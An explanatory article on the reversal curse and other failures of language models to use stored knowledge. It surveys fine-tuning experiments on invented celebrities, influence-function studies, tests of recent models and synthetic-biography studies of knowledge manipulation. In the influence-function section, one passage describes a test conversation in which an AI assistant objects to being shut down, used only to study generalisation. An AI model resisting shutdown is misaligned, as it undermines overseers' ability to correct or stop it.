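# The Reversal Curse and Other Failures to Use Stored Knowledge, Across Model Sizes

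## How a language model learns a fact, and why order matters

A language model is a program that predicts text, and it picks up most of its knowledge of the world by learning to do so. A model can recite a fact in the form its training text used, yet fail when asked about the same fact in a different way. The best-known example is the reversal curse, in which a model trained on a fact in one order ("A is B") often cannot produce A when given B. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) named the effect and found it at every model size tested. Models can also fail when a question requires them to classify a stored fact, compare it with another, or combine two facts they learned separately.

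Suppose a model's training text contains the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" and nothing else about her. The model may well answer "Who was Valentina Tereshkova?" This is a forward query, because the cue and answer come in the same order as in training. The model will probably fail on the reverse query, "Who was the first woman to travel to space?" A person who could answer one of these questions could answer the other.

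### Next-token prediction

GPT, Claude and Llama are autoregressive models, which predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe the procedure in *Speech and Language Processing*. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. To generate text, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. During training, it predicts each token in text that people have already written, and the training program looks up the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The penalty, called the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The loss is about 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, about 4.6 for 0.01, and zero for 1. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to lower the average loss.

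Take one sentence from the experiments of Berglund and colleagues, about an invented person: "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'." Call the name A and the description B, and write P(y | x) for the probability of y given x. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its parts, each given everything to its left. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the loss for this sentence, before dividing by its length, is

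L = −log P(A) − log P(is | A) − log P(B | A is)

The model learns the fact through the third term, which training lowers by making the description more likely after the name. No term in the sum measures how well the model predicts the name from the description. The model predicts "Daphne" and "Barrington" before the film is mentioned, so the sentence gives it no practice at getting from the film to its director.

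A language model assigns probabilities to strings, and "A is B" and "B is A" are different strings, so making one more likely doesn't have to make the other more likely. Bayes' rule doesn't change this. It gives P(A | B) from P(B | A) and how common A and B are on their own, but here both conditional probabilities describe strings with the name first and the description second. The reverse query puts the description first.

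This explains why training on "A is B" doesn't directly teach the reverse, but not why models fail to generalise to it. A model uses the same weights for every prompt, and models often generalise in ways that no single training sentence requires. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a very small case, a one-layer autoregressive model whose relevant weights start at zero and which trains only on the two-token sequence AB. It proves that the probability of B after A rises to 1, while the probability of A after B stays exactly at chance (one divided by the vocabulary size), however long training continues. Large models have many layers and learn from a lot of other text, so answering the question for them requires experiments.

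### When "B is A" really follows

A model is right not to infer "an animal is a dog" from "a dog is an animal". The word "is" has at least two meanings, and *The Logic Notes*, a course text from the Australian National University, warns students not to confuse them. In "George Orwell is Eric Blair", it means that both names refer to the same man. In "a dog is an animal", it places dogs in a category, so the sentence can't be reversed.

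Identity is symmetric, meaning that if x = y, then y = x. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relative Identity* derives this from two more basic principles, that everything is identical to itself and that identical things share all their properties. Since x has the property of being identical to x, if x = y then y has that property too. This symmetry is why Berglund and colleagues wrote descriptions meant to fit exactly one person, so that if Daphne Barrington is *the* director of the film, the director of the film is Daphne Barrington.

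Many facts that don't state an identity can still be reversed if the relation changes along with the order. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, give the example that if Alice's husband is Bob, then Bob's wife is Alice. Swapping only the names would produce the false statement "Bob's husband is Alice". *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models* (2026) states the general rule that the inverse of a relation R holds between x and y exactly when R holds between y and x. Jeon and colleagues define the reversal curse as a failure on the proper inverse of a learned relation, and they point out that a test that only swaps the names may give a model credit for reversing things it shouldn't.

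Even when a question has only one right answer, its proper inverse can have several. For example, a person's biological mother may have other children. Berglund and colleagues asked models to name a celebrity's parent and then to name that parent's child. They asked the second question ten times, in case the model named a sibling.

Some linguists go further, and *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) argues that sentences in natural language are seldom reversible at all. For example, "A mental illness is the same as a physical illness" makes a different point when the two illnesses are exchanged. That's true of sentences, and it is a fair objection to treating "A is B" as an equation. It is a weaker objection to a test that asks who directed a film, and the paper accepts that one might reasonably expect truly symmetric knowledge to be reversible. Berglund and colleagues also have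 an argument that doesn't depend on logic. People vary the order of what they say, so text that contains "A is B" is more likely than other text to contain "B is A" as well. A model that had learned this pattern would raise the probability of "B is A" after training on "A is B". This seems the better reason to expect reversal, since language models learn to predict what people write rather than what is true.

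### Weights, prompts and invented facts

Text can reach a model in three ways. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. In fine-tuning, the pretrained model continues training on a smaller set of texts, often with the same loss. Both change the model's weights. The third way is a prompt, the text a user gives the model when using it. A prompt affects only the computation for that text and leaves the weights unchanged. Researchers call information supplied this way "in-context".

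GPT-3 models can reverse a fact almost perfectly when it is in the prompt, but they almost always fail when they have to recall it from their weights in the opposite order from the one they learned. Berglund and colleagues put "A is B" statements in the prompts of four GPT-3 models, along with three worked examples, and asked for the reverse. Accuracy was 100% except for the smallest model in one direction, where it was about 97%.

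To study how a model retrieves a fact from its weights, an experimenter has to know how the model learned it. This is rarely possible with real facts, because pretraining datasets are vast, outsiders often don't know exactly what they contain, and a well-known fact will appear in both orders, sometimes within one paragraph. A model that correctly names the first woman in space may have reversed a sentence from its training data, or the data may have stated the fact in that order too. Invented facts remove this ambiguity. Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 make up people and descriptions, fine-tuned other models on each fact in a single order, and then tested them in both. Because the answer cannot already be in the pretraining data, a model that answers the reverse query correctly more often than chance must have generalised.

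Fine-tuning a pretrained model on a few dozen invented celebrities may not store facts in the weights the way pretraining does for real celebrities, a limitation that Berglund and colleagues acknowledge. The alternative is to pretrain a model from scratch on invented text, which gives the experimenter full control but usually means working with a small model.

### Two ways to score an answer

Exact-match accuracy is the simpler measure. The experimenter sets the model's temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely token. An answer counts only if it matches the correct one exactly. This measure is easy to interpret but crude. Long descriptions are harder to match than names because they have more words that could differ. The measure also misses partial progress. If training raised the probability of "Daphne Barrington"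 from one in a million to one in a thousand, the model would have learned a good deal, but it would still score zero.

The other measure compares the log-probability that the model assigns to the correct name, given the description, with that of a random wrong name. Berglund and colleagues formally define the reversal curse as holding when P(correct name | description) is no higher than P(random name | description). They drew the random name from the same fine-tuning set. This matters because fine-tuning could make all the invented names more likely without linking any of them to its description. For each fact, they averaged over ten phrasings that the model had not seen in training, then ran two statistical tests for a difference between the log-probabilities of the correct and random names.

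Other work supports using both measures. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) examined six tasks on which smaller models scored near chance, and concluded that greater size was improving those models in ways the headline scores didn't show. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises researchers to switch from exact match to a continuous score, where they can, before announcing that an ability has suddenly appeared. The same advice applies before announcing that an ability is absent. Both measures record only what a model would write, so neither shows what it has "deduced".

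### Answering with and without written steps

Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, gives the example of a question that needs two facts: which writer won the literature Nobel in the year Taylor Swift was born? A model can write a chain of thought, which is a series of intermediate steps before the answer. It might write that Swift was born in 1989 and that Camilo José Cela won the 1989 prize, so the answer is Cela. In out-of-context reasoning, the model instead answers at once, using information from training that isn't in the prompt and writing no steps. Presumably it joins the two facts somewhere in its internal computation. Evans admits that one often can't be sure the model didn't simply memorise the answer, so he picks questions that nobody is likely to have written down.

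Writing "1989" helps because it puts a fact from the weights into the text, where the model can use it as the cue for the next fact. But the model has to retrieve the first fact before it can write it, so a chain of thought faces the same obstacle as a direct answer. If a model stored who directed "A Journey Through Time" only from name to film, it has no obvious first step to write when asked for the director. It could list directors and check each one in the forward direction, but this works only if the list includes the right name. Jeon and colleagues make the general point that written reasoning helps a model handle evidence it already has available, but doesn't guarantee that a reverse query will retrieve that evidence.

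The same issue arises with training text about AI assistants. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a statement that the Pangolin assistant answers in German. To behave that way itself, a model trained on this statement must get from something in the prompt, such as the name of the company that makes Pangolin, to the name "Pangolin", then from the name to the behaviour, and then from a description of the behaviour to actually writing German. Unless the prompt specifies which assistant to play, the model also needs self-locating knowledge, meaning knowledge that the description is about itself. Each of these links has a direction, and the model may have learned it in only one direction during training.

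### What a flat curve covers

Researchers measure a model's size by its number of weights, or parameters, and plot scores against size. Flat scaling means the score doesn't improve as models get larger, within the sizes tested. The GPT-3 models that Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned range from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, a factor of 500, and a flat line over that range is substantial evidence. That evidence would be weaker if nothing else improved over the same range, but in separate chatbot experiments, Berglund and colleagues found that out-of-context reasoning improved with size in both GPT-3 and Llama-1.

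A trend measured across a set of models may not continue in larger ones. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) examined eleven tasks on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones, and found that on six of them performance improved again once the models were large enough. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. They also compared two studies that shared some tasks, including BoolQ, a reading-comprehension test. BoolQ showed no trend in one study because the models were too similar in how well they predicted text, but a trend appeared in the other study, which covered a wider range.

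A plot of performance against model size also holds everything else fixed, most importantly the training data and method. The loss for "A is B" has the same three terms at 350 million parameters as at 175 billion, and P(A | B) is not one of them, so there is some reason to expect performance on reversal to stay flat if only size changes. That expectation no longer holds if the training changes too. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that models answer reverse queries when training explicitly makes them predict the first-named entity. Berglund and colleagues acknowledged at the outset that some setting they hadn't tried might avoid the failure. Ma and colleagues later found one, using a different recipe for the fine-tuning data to raise a one-billion-parameter model's success on reverse queries from near zero to 50%.

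## Trained on "A is B", tested on "B is A"

Most of the direct evidence for the reversal curse comes from three experiments by Berglund and colleagues. In two of them, the researchers fine-tuned models on text they had prepared, so they knew which order each model had seen. The largest model in these controlled tests was the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. In the other experiment, they asked finished models about real celebrities and their parents. They tested GPT-4 only in this experiment and didn't know what its training data contained about these people, so its failures are a different kind of evidence from those in the controlled tests.

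### Invented celebrities

For Experiment 1, the researchers randomly divided their invented celebrities into three groups of 30. In the first group, the name always comes first, as in the sentence about Daphne Barrington. In the second, the description always comes first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". In the third, each fact appears in both orders, in separate documents, and this group served only as extra training material. Each fact has 30 paraphrases in each order used, for a total of 3,600 short documents. Later papers have reused the dataset, including *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025).

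Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 at four sizes, three times at each size with different random seeds. Some of the ten test prompts for each fact were questions ("Who is [description]?") and others were sentences for the model to finish ("The [description] is called"). The 175-billion-parameter model had these exact-match scores:

| Order in training | Tested in the same order | Tested in the opposite order |
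|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The model clearly learned the facts, and it scored only 50.0% partly because matching a description exactly is hard. In the opposite order, the scores show no learning. Picking at random among the 30 names in that group would have given the right director of "A Journey Through Time" about 3.3% of the time, so GPT-3 wasn't guessing within the right group. Perhaps fine-tuning had taught it to follow any description with a name from the description-first group, and none of those names was correct here.

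The researchers also compared the log-probabilities of the correct name and a random name, using the name-first facts in all twelve fine-tuning runs. The table gives both averages for each run, with the p-value from a t-test, which is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if there were really none.

| Parameters | Correct name | Random name | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | −10.69, −10.71, −11.12 | −10.54, −10.28, −10.15 | 0.77, 0.47, 0.15 |
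| 1.3 billion | −10.31, −9.93, −11.43 | −9.32, −9.65, −10.98 | 0.11, 0.62, 0.43 |
| 6.7 billion | −10.41, −10.56, −10.20 | −9.61, −10.00, −9.26 | 0.24, 0.32, 0.07 |
| 175 billion | −10.47, −19.49, −10.87 | −10.28, −18.79, −11.15 | 0.81, 0.66, 0.62 |

A log-probability of −10.5 corresponds to about one chance in 36,000. None of the twelve differences is statistically significant at the 0.05 level, and a second test, which compares the whole distribution of values, showed no significant difference either. In eleven of the twelve runs, the correct name was slightly less likely than the random one. But the runs aren't independent, since they all used the same 30 facts, and the pattern might only mean that the random names included some that the model had learned to produce after a description. With 30 facts per run, the tests could have missed a very small advantage for the correct name. The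 results show no sign of one, though, or of the correct name becoming more likely relative to the random one as the models get larger.

### Attempts to make the models generalise

In the online discussion of the paper, Berglund, Tong and colleagues said they were looking for counterexamples to the curse. They wanted a setup in which a model would answer the reverse query even though no training document gave that fact in the reverse order, so adding the reversed sentences would have defeated the purpose.

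Two of their attempts were already part of the main dataset, and neither helped. The dataset included 30 facts in both orders to teach the model that such facts can be reversed. It also included paraphrases, because the researchers had found in earlier work that a model generalises better from a fact it has seen in many wordings. All the paraphrases of the test facts kept the original order.

Berglund and colleagues also tried 20 combinations of learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) and batch size (how many examples go into one update) on the smallest GPT-3, and another 12 on Llama-7b, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta. Accuracy in the opposite order stayed near zero throughout. They then enlarged the dataset to 100 facts per group with 100 paraphrases each, or 40,000 documents. After training on this larger dataset, the smallest GPT-3 named the person 99.9% of the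 time for description-first facts asked in the trained order, and 0.0% of the time for name-first facts asked in reverse.

They also tried prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains numerical inputs placed before the prompt. They trained Llama-7b this way on 30 variations of the sentence about Daphne Barrington, then compared how well it predicted her name from the description of her film and from descriptions of other people. The two losses were almost the same, so the model hadn't linked the film to her.

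These attempts covered the smaller models better than the large ones. The researchers chose the training settings on the 350-million-parameter GPT-3 and reused them for the other sizes. They trained on the larger dataset only once, also at 350 million parameters. A 175-billion-parameter model might conceivably need different settings, but these were good enough for it to learn the facts in the trained order.

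One reader of the post by Berglund and colleagues pointed to a blog post that reported some success at reversal after changing the experiment to train on the whole sentence, rather than only its second half, and to attach the invented description to a famous name, Tom Cruise. The researchers replied that they had also trained on the whole sentence, and that a model fine-tuned only on facts about Tom Cruise might simply have become more likely to write "Tom Cruise" after any prompt.

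Another reader suggested that fine-tuning is a poor test, especially of large models, because a large model has learned in pretraining that it has no information about Daphne Barrington, and a few hundred sentences may not undo that. A weaker model might therefore do better. The researchers answered that they had got the same result with a 350-million-parameter model and with Llama-1, which they trained for many epochs (passes through the data) over a range of settings. The reader also predicted that order would matter less for strong models if the facts appeared in pretraining. Experiment 1 can't settle that, although Berglund and colleagues note that Allen-Zhu and Li found the same complete failure in models they trained from scratch on synthetic data.

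### Instructions in the opposite order

Experiment 3 uses instructions instead of facts. The researchers wrote 1,100 question-and-answer pairs, such as "What was your favorite book as a child?" and "Charlotte's Web". One dataset has instructions of the form "Answer [question] with [answer]", and the other has "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]". For 1,000 of the pairs, the training data also includes the question followed by its answer, as an example of following the instruction. The test uses the remaining 100 pairs, for which the training data contains only the instruction.

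Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-1 models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, using five random seeds for each. All of them scored above 80% when the training instructions put the question before the answer, and below 7% when the answer came first. The test prompt was the same in both cases, a question for the model to answer. The few correct answers in the answer-first case were probably luck, because the answers are related in meaning to the questions, and a model that repeats a learned answer on a suitable subject will sometimes be right. Training for longer didn't help, and accuracy in this case kept fluctuating between 0% and 7%.

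This experiment also avoids the objection that "A is B" doesn't always imply "B is A". The two forms of the instruction require exactly the same behaviour, and neither relies on the word "is", so logical ambiguity can't explain a failure to use the answer-first form.

### When the fact is in the prompt

Even the smallest GPT-3 model could reverse these facts almost perfectly when they were in its prompt, so an inability to reverse them doesn't explain its failure in Experiment 1. Some other models fail even with the fact in the prompt. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) tested in-context reversal with statements about fathers and sons. GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, strongly preferred a wrong name even after full pretraining on web text, while the much larger Mistral-7B showed signs of having overcome the problem. The GPT-3 models had three worked examples in their prompts,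 which may have made the task easier. Still, models seem to get better at this kind of reversal as they grow and train on more text.

### Word order in pretraining data

Grosse, Bae and colleagues at Anthropic found independent evidence by studying pretraining, with no fine-tuning. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) covers models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. An influence function estimates how much a model's log-probability for a completion would change if its training data had included one more copy of a given text. Researchers can therefore estimate which texts a model's answer depends on without retraining the model for each one.

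They first looked for the real pretraining texts that most raised the 810-million-parameter model's probability of completing "The first President of the United States was" with "George Washington". The top texts all contained both phrases, and the office consistently came before the name.

To test this, they invented a fact, "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff", and estimated the influence of many possible training sentences on it. Rewording a sentence made little difference so long as it kept its meaning and the name came last. Putting the name first cut the influence sharply, though not to zero. Deleting the words about the presidency from the name-first sentence left its influence unchanged, so the remaining influence came only from the string "Zorald Pfaff", which becomes more likely after a model is trained on it in any context. They found the same pattern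 with an invented substance, gleem, composed of "hydrogenium and oxium". Berglund and colleagues found much the same thing when they measured the output of their fine-tuned models, which gave the right name no higher probability than a wrong one from the same dataset.

The effect extends beyond single facts to translation. Grosse and colleagues examined a passage in English followed by its Mandarin translation. Of the 100 texts that most influenced the 52-billion-parameter model's translation, the majority gave the English first. The paper reports that swapping the two languages within those texts reduced their influence by at least a factor of ten. In the example it prints, influence fell by less, from 0.116 to 0.030, but Mandarin text with no English scored 0.020, so the English contributed very little when it came second. The researchers report a consistent trend at other model sizes.

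In the same study, a larger model drew on its training data more abstractly than a smaller one. One test used a conversation in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. The texts that most influenced the 810-million-parameter model shared words with the conversation, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little else to do with it. The texts that most influenced the 52-billion-parameter model shared the conversation's theme, and one was a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal asks its crew to stay. The larger model was still sensitive to word order, and I think that is better evidence of a specific failure than it would be if nothing had improved with size.

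Influence functions estimate the effect of small changes around a model's final weights. Grosse and colleagues say that models might learn to generalise across word orders through larger changes during training, which the method can't detect. Their results also depend on a series of approximations and on models that outsiders can't examine. Experiment 1 avoids these problems by measuring what models do after actual training, although that training is fine-tuning on invented sentences.

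### Tom Cruise's mother

For Experiment 2, Berglund and colleagues took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb and asked GPT-4 to name their parents. It succeeded 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 pairs of celebrity and parent. They then asked GPT-4 to name a child of each parent, and it named the celebrity 33% of the time. For instance, GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but not Tom Cruise as her son.

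The paper also gives a figure of 28% for the same task. The 33% counts a success if any of the ten answers about a parent was right, while the 28% appears to be the average share of right answers over the ten attempts. Together the figures imply that where GPT-4 named the celebrity at least once, it did so about 85% of the time, so for most pairs it either succeeded consistently or failed consistently. The researchers warn that a slightly different prompt might raise the score. They instructed the model to reply "I don't know" when it had no answer and included an example, which may have discouraged guesses about little-known people.

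The selection of pairs favours the forward direction. The test included a pair only if GPT-4 had already named the parent, so it excluded any pair GPT-4 could answer only in reverse. But this can't explain the whole gap. The 1,573 pairs tested are 79% of a possible 2,000, two parents for each celebrity. GPT-4 named the child in about 520 of those tested. Even if it could also have named the child in all 427 excluded pairs, which is implausible, it would score 47% in reverse against 79% forward.

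A more serious objection is that an obscure parent is a weaker cue than a famous child. One reader of the post by Berglund and colleagues compared the task to a search. A search for "Tom Cruise" can go straight to the most famous person of that name, whereas a search for "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" has to consider every woman with that name and all their children. Another reader expected people to show the same gap, because they remember the information as a fact about the celebrity. A third expected the opposite, since people often recognise a name they couldn't have produced themselves. The researchers conceded that Tom Cruise was a bad example, because his mother goes by more than one name, but thought most of their other examples were valid.

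This kind of failure can also occur when the question names a famous physicist, so obscurity doesn't explain every case. A reader reported asking ChatGPT what work won Ed Witten a Fields Medal in 1990. It replied that he had never won one, but included him when asked who won the medal that year. This is only an anecdote, but it fits a model that learned the fact mainly from lists of winners.

GPT-4's later training might also have suppressed its answers. OpenAI may have trained it not to reveal information about private individuals, and this may have generalized to the parents of celebrities. To check, Berglund and colleagues ran the test on Llama-1 base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. All of them were much better at identifying the parent than the child. This result answers the privacy objection well, but it doesn't address the weaker cue, which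 is the same for Llama-1, or the unknown contents of the training data.

The researchers' explanation is that web text puts the celebrity before the parent more often than the other way round. Such an imbalance would hurt a model with the reversal curse much more than one that could reverse what it learned. The results are consistent with GPT-4 having the curse, but they are also roughly consistent with obscure names just being poor cues, and the researchers rightly call their conclusions from this experiment tentative.

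Some readers doubted that the failure matters, since facts people care about tend to appear in both orders. Berglund and colleagues largely agreed about everyday use, but were more concerned about scientific work, which may depend on facts too new or too neglected to have been written down both ways. A model can also get around the failure by going through candidates in the forward direction. One reader found that GPT-4 usually named Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son if the prompt told it to first list celebrities and their mothers.

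### Reversal in models from 2025 and 2026

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test on real facts. It tests 13 models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. These models came well after GPT-4, though newer ones have since replaced them. Each fact links two entities, and the order in which Wikipedia mentions them sets the direction. A direct question asks for the later entity and a reverse question asks for the earlier one. For example, the article on the Scottish band Love and Money names the band and then its bassist, Bobby Paterson. The direct question asks who the bassist was, and the reverse question asks which band he formed with three former members of Friends Again.

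The researchers wanted to separate facts a model has never learned from facts it has learned but can't retrieve. They gave each model the Wikipedia passage up to the point where the answer appears, and counted the fact as "encoded" if the model could supply the answer. For encoded facts, they asked two wordings of the direct question and two of the reverse question, eight times each. To pass, a model had to get more than half the gradable answers right on both wordings.

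Without a chain of thought before the answer, GPT-5 passed the direct test on 82.9% of encoded facts and the reverse test on 74%. All the other models except Gemini 2.5 Flash also did worse in reverse. With a chain of thought, GPT-5 gained about 12 points on direct questions and 19 on reverse ones, which cut the gap from 9 points to 2.

A 9-point gap is far smaller than the one Berglund and colleagues found with GPT-4, but the difference doesn't show how much models have improved. Calderon and colleagues asked about different facts, and they added details to reverse questions that would otherwise have had several answers. For example, a question about which film premiered at a certain festival also names the director. Such details give the model more information than a parent's name does. The training data is unknown here too, so the models may have seen some of the facts in both orders.

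The test for encoding could also have favoured direct questions, since the test and those questions ask for the same entity. The researchers repeated the analysis on all the facts, encoded or not, and reverse questions remained substantially harder. They also compared questions with the same type of answer, such as a person or a place, and saw the same trends.

Larger models still have the problem in this data. Small models tend to fail a fact in both directions. As models get larger, they fail fewer facts that way, and failing only the reverse question becomes the most common kind of failure, at 40% to 50% of the facts a model doesn't pass. This is partly to be expected as other failures become rarer. But direction remains a major source of error even in models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3, which encoded 95% to 98% of the facts in the test.

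The reverse penalty disappeared when the researchers offered four possible answers. Nine of the 13 models did better in reverse than in the direct order, and the other four did about equally well in both. This shows that the models have the information and that the right prompt can bring it out. Calderon and colleagues go further and conclude that models have the association in both directions and only struggle to recall it. The result doesn't establish this, because a model with only forward associations could pass the test by checking each choice in turn. If the choices include Love and Money, for example, the model can go from the band's name to Bobby Paterson in the order it learned.

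Thinking may help in a similar way, by putting candidates or related facts into the text. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to test two explanations for why reasoning helps models answer simple factual questions that need no intermediate steps. The extra tokens may give the model more computation before it answers, and writing down related facts may make the right one easier to retrieve. Calderon and colleagues report that both contribute. However, thinking narrowed the gap between direct and reverse questions in only nine of their 13 models. The exceptions were Gemini 2.5 Flash and models from Google's Gemma 3 family, which have at most 27 billion parameters. The Gemma models had no special training in reasoning and wrote out steps only because they were prompted to. They are also smaller than the leading models, so it's unclear which difference matters.

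None of this shows what a current model does with a fact it has seen in only one order. Controlled tests on newer models have used small ones, such as the one-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-1B in Ma and colleagues' work and models of seven and eight billion parameters in Jeon and colleagues'. There seems to be no published equivalent of Experiment 1 for a leading model of 2025 or 2026, with or without a chain of thought, so the largest model known to have failed under controlled conditions is still the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

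## Synthetic biographies: classifying, comparing and searching stored facts

The experiments on invented celebrities asked models to complete a fact from one end or the other. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested what they call knowledge manipulation, which means answering a question that requires an operation on a stored fact. For example, they asked whether a person's birth month is even, or which of two people studied the higher-ranked subject. They trained their models from scratch, so the models learned the facts during pretraining rather than in a short round of fine-tuning.

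### 100,000 invented people

Their main dataset describes 100,000 people, each with a full name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. A program chooses the attributes independently and at random, except for the work city, which is always where the employer has its headquarters. One biography begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996." The next five sentences give her birth city (Princeton), university (MIT), major (Communications), employer (Meta Platforms) and work city (Menlo Park).

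The attributes are independent, so a model can't work out Anya's major from her university and must have stored the major to answer correctly. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) adapted the same dataset partly for this reason, and partly because earlier work suggests that small models trained on these biographies store and use knowledge much as large ones do.

Before testing manipulation, Allen-Zhu and Li made sure the models could retrieve the facts. Models trained on a single biography of each person correctly answered only 9.7% of simple questions such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" With five biographies per person, each in different words and with the sentences shuffled, the average was over 96.6%. The classification and comparison tests use models trained on this richer data. These models can give nearly 100% of birth dates and 98% of majors, so when they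 fail the tests, it's rarely because they don't have the fact.

Allen-Zhu and Li train every model on all the biographies, then fine-tune it on questions about up to half of the people and test it on the other half. The fine-tuning questions teach the model the task, for instance that October counts as an even month. At test time, it has to apply this to people whose biographies were in its training data but who did not appear in the fine-tuning questions.

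### Retrieving part of a date

The simplest task is to retrieve part of an attribute. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model may correctly give Anya's full birth date and still get her birth year wrong when asked for the year alone. The biographies write dates in the American order, so training makes "1996" more likely after "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2,". A question about the year leaves out the month and day, but a model that writes the whole date produces them before it reaches the year. Even the well-trained models could retrieve the day of the month only 82.3% of the time.

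The same thing can happen with two attributes. In one version of the data, the employer always comes before the work city. Models trained on it could answer "Which company and where did Anya work for?" almost perfectly, but did far worse when they had to name the city first. The city depends entirely on the company, so a model that knows Anya worked for Meta has enough information to name Menlo Park, but it has learned to recall the city by first recalling the company. When the training biographies gave the facts in shuffled order, models could answer in either order.

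### Classifying and comparing

To test classification, Allen-Zhu and Li asked models whether a person was born in an even month. They also gave each of the 100 majors an arbitrary "luckiness" score from 0 to 99, with Computer Science at 0, Communications at 28 and Music at 99. They then asked for the remainder when a major's score is divided by 5, 20 or 100. To test comparison, they asked which of two people had the later birth month or the luckier major, and by how much.

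Some models were fine-tuned on questions followed directly by answers, and others on a mixture in which half the examples also include a hint stating the relevant facts before the answer. For the question of how much luckier Anya's major is than Sabrina's, the hint is "Communications; Music" and the answer is −71. The hint serves as a one-step chain of thought. At test time, the model receives the question without a hint, along with a special token that signals whether to write its own hint first or answer at once.

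These are the scores for a small GPT-2 model after training on questions about 50,000 people, as percentages:

| Task | Chance | Trained and tested without hints | Trained with hints, tested with | Trained with hints, tested without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 50.0 | 95.3 | 99.5 | 97.5 |
| Whose birth month is later? | 54.2 | 85.6 | 99.0 | 86.7 |
| Difference between birth months | 8.3 | 67.2 | 95.4 | 63.0 |
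| Score of the major | 1.0 | 91.7 | 99.0 | 90.7 |
| Remainder of that score after dividing by 5 | 20.0 | 31.6 | 99.3 | 34.2 |
| Whose major is luckier? | 50.5 | 53.9 | 99.6 | 55.0 |
| Difference between the two scores | 1.0 | 1.1 | 98.4 | 1.2 |

The model does well on months here, but only because it has seen so many examples. With 10,000 people in the training set, it classified months as odd or even with 75.9% accuracy, and with 2,500 it managed 60.4%. A dozen or so examples should in principle be enough, since there are only twelve months. Allen-Zhu and Li sometimes write that models "fail" at this task without a hint, but they put it better in their abstract, where they write that models can't manipulate knowledge *efficiently*.

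Without a hint, the model can give the luckiness score of a new person's major 91.7% of the time, choosing among 100 numbers. But it can rarely give the remainder when that number is divided by 5, although there are only five possible answers. Allen-Zhu and Li treat the first task as rephrasing, since each number is just another name for a major. The second task also requires putting 20 unrelated majors into one group, which the model mostly fails to learn from the same number of people.

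The difficulty arises when the model has to apply an operation to something it must recall. A lack of information can't explain this, because examples about the same people are enough for near-perfect scores when the model writes the major first. The arithmetic isn't too hard to do silently either, since Allen-Zhu and Li note that GPT-4 can say whether the sum of two numbers from 1 to 12 is even without writing the sum, provided the numbers are in the prompt.

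### Why hints stop helping when they're gone

When a model writes a hint before answering, its accuracy depends almost entirely on whether the hint is correct. After training on 10,000 people, the GPT-2 model wrote the right birth month 91.0% of the time. If it always classified correctly after a correct hint and guessed otherwise, it would score 91.0% plus half of the remaining 9.0%, or 95.5%, but it scored 94.2%. Calderon and colleagues found a similar dependence in models from 2025. Thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but couldn't recall directly, but only 5% to 20% of the facts it hadn't stored.

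Practice with hints hardly helps a model carry out the operation without them, as the last column of the table shows. For luckier majors, it raised accuracy without hints from 53.9% to 55.0%.

The loss function from the first section suggests why. Write Q for the question about Anya's birth month. An example with a hint contributes the terms

−log P(October | Q) − log P(Yes | Q, October)

and an example without one contributes

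−log P(Yes | Q)

The first pair of terms trains the model to recall a month and to classify a month that is already in the text, but neither term requires it to do both at once. If the model's probabilities were consistent with one another, the probability of a direct Yes would equal the sum of P(month | Q) × P(Yes | Q, month) over the twelve months. Training doesn't enforce this consistency, just as it doesn't make P(A | B) agree with P(B | A).

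The way these models compute is probably another reason. They are all transformers, networks that process text through a stack of layers. When the hint is in the text, "October" enters at the bottom of the stack and every layer can work on it. Without the hint, the month appears partway up the stack, if at all, and only the layers above can classify it. A model that has learned to classify the written word may have nothing in those upper layers that can classify the recalled month. This is an inference from the results and from later work on the internals of small models, since Allen-Zhu and Li measured only what their models wrote.

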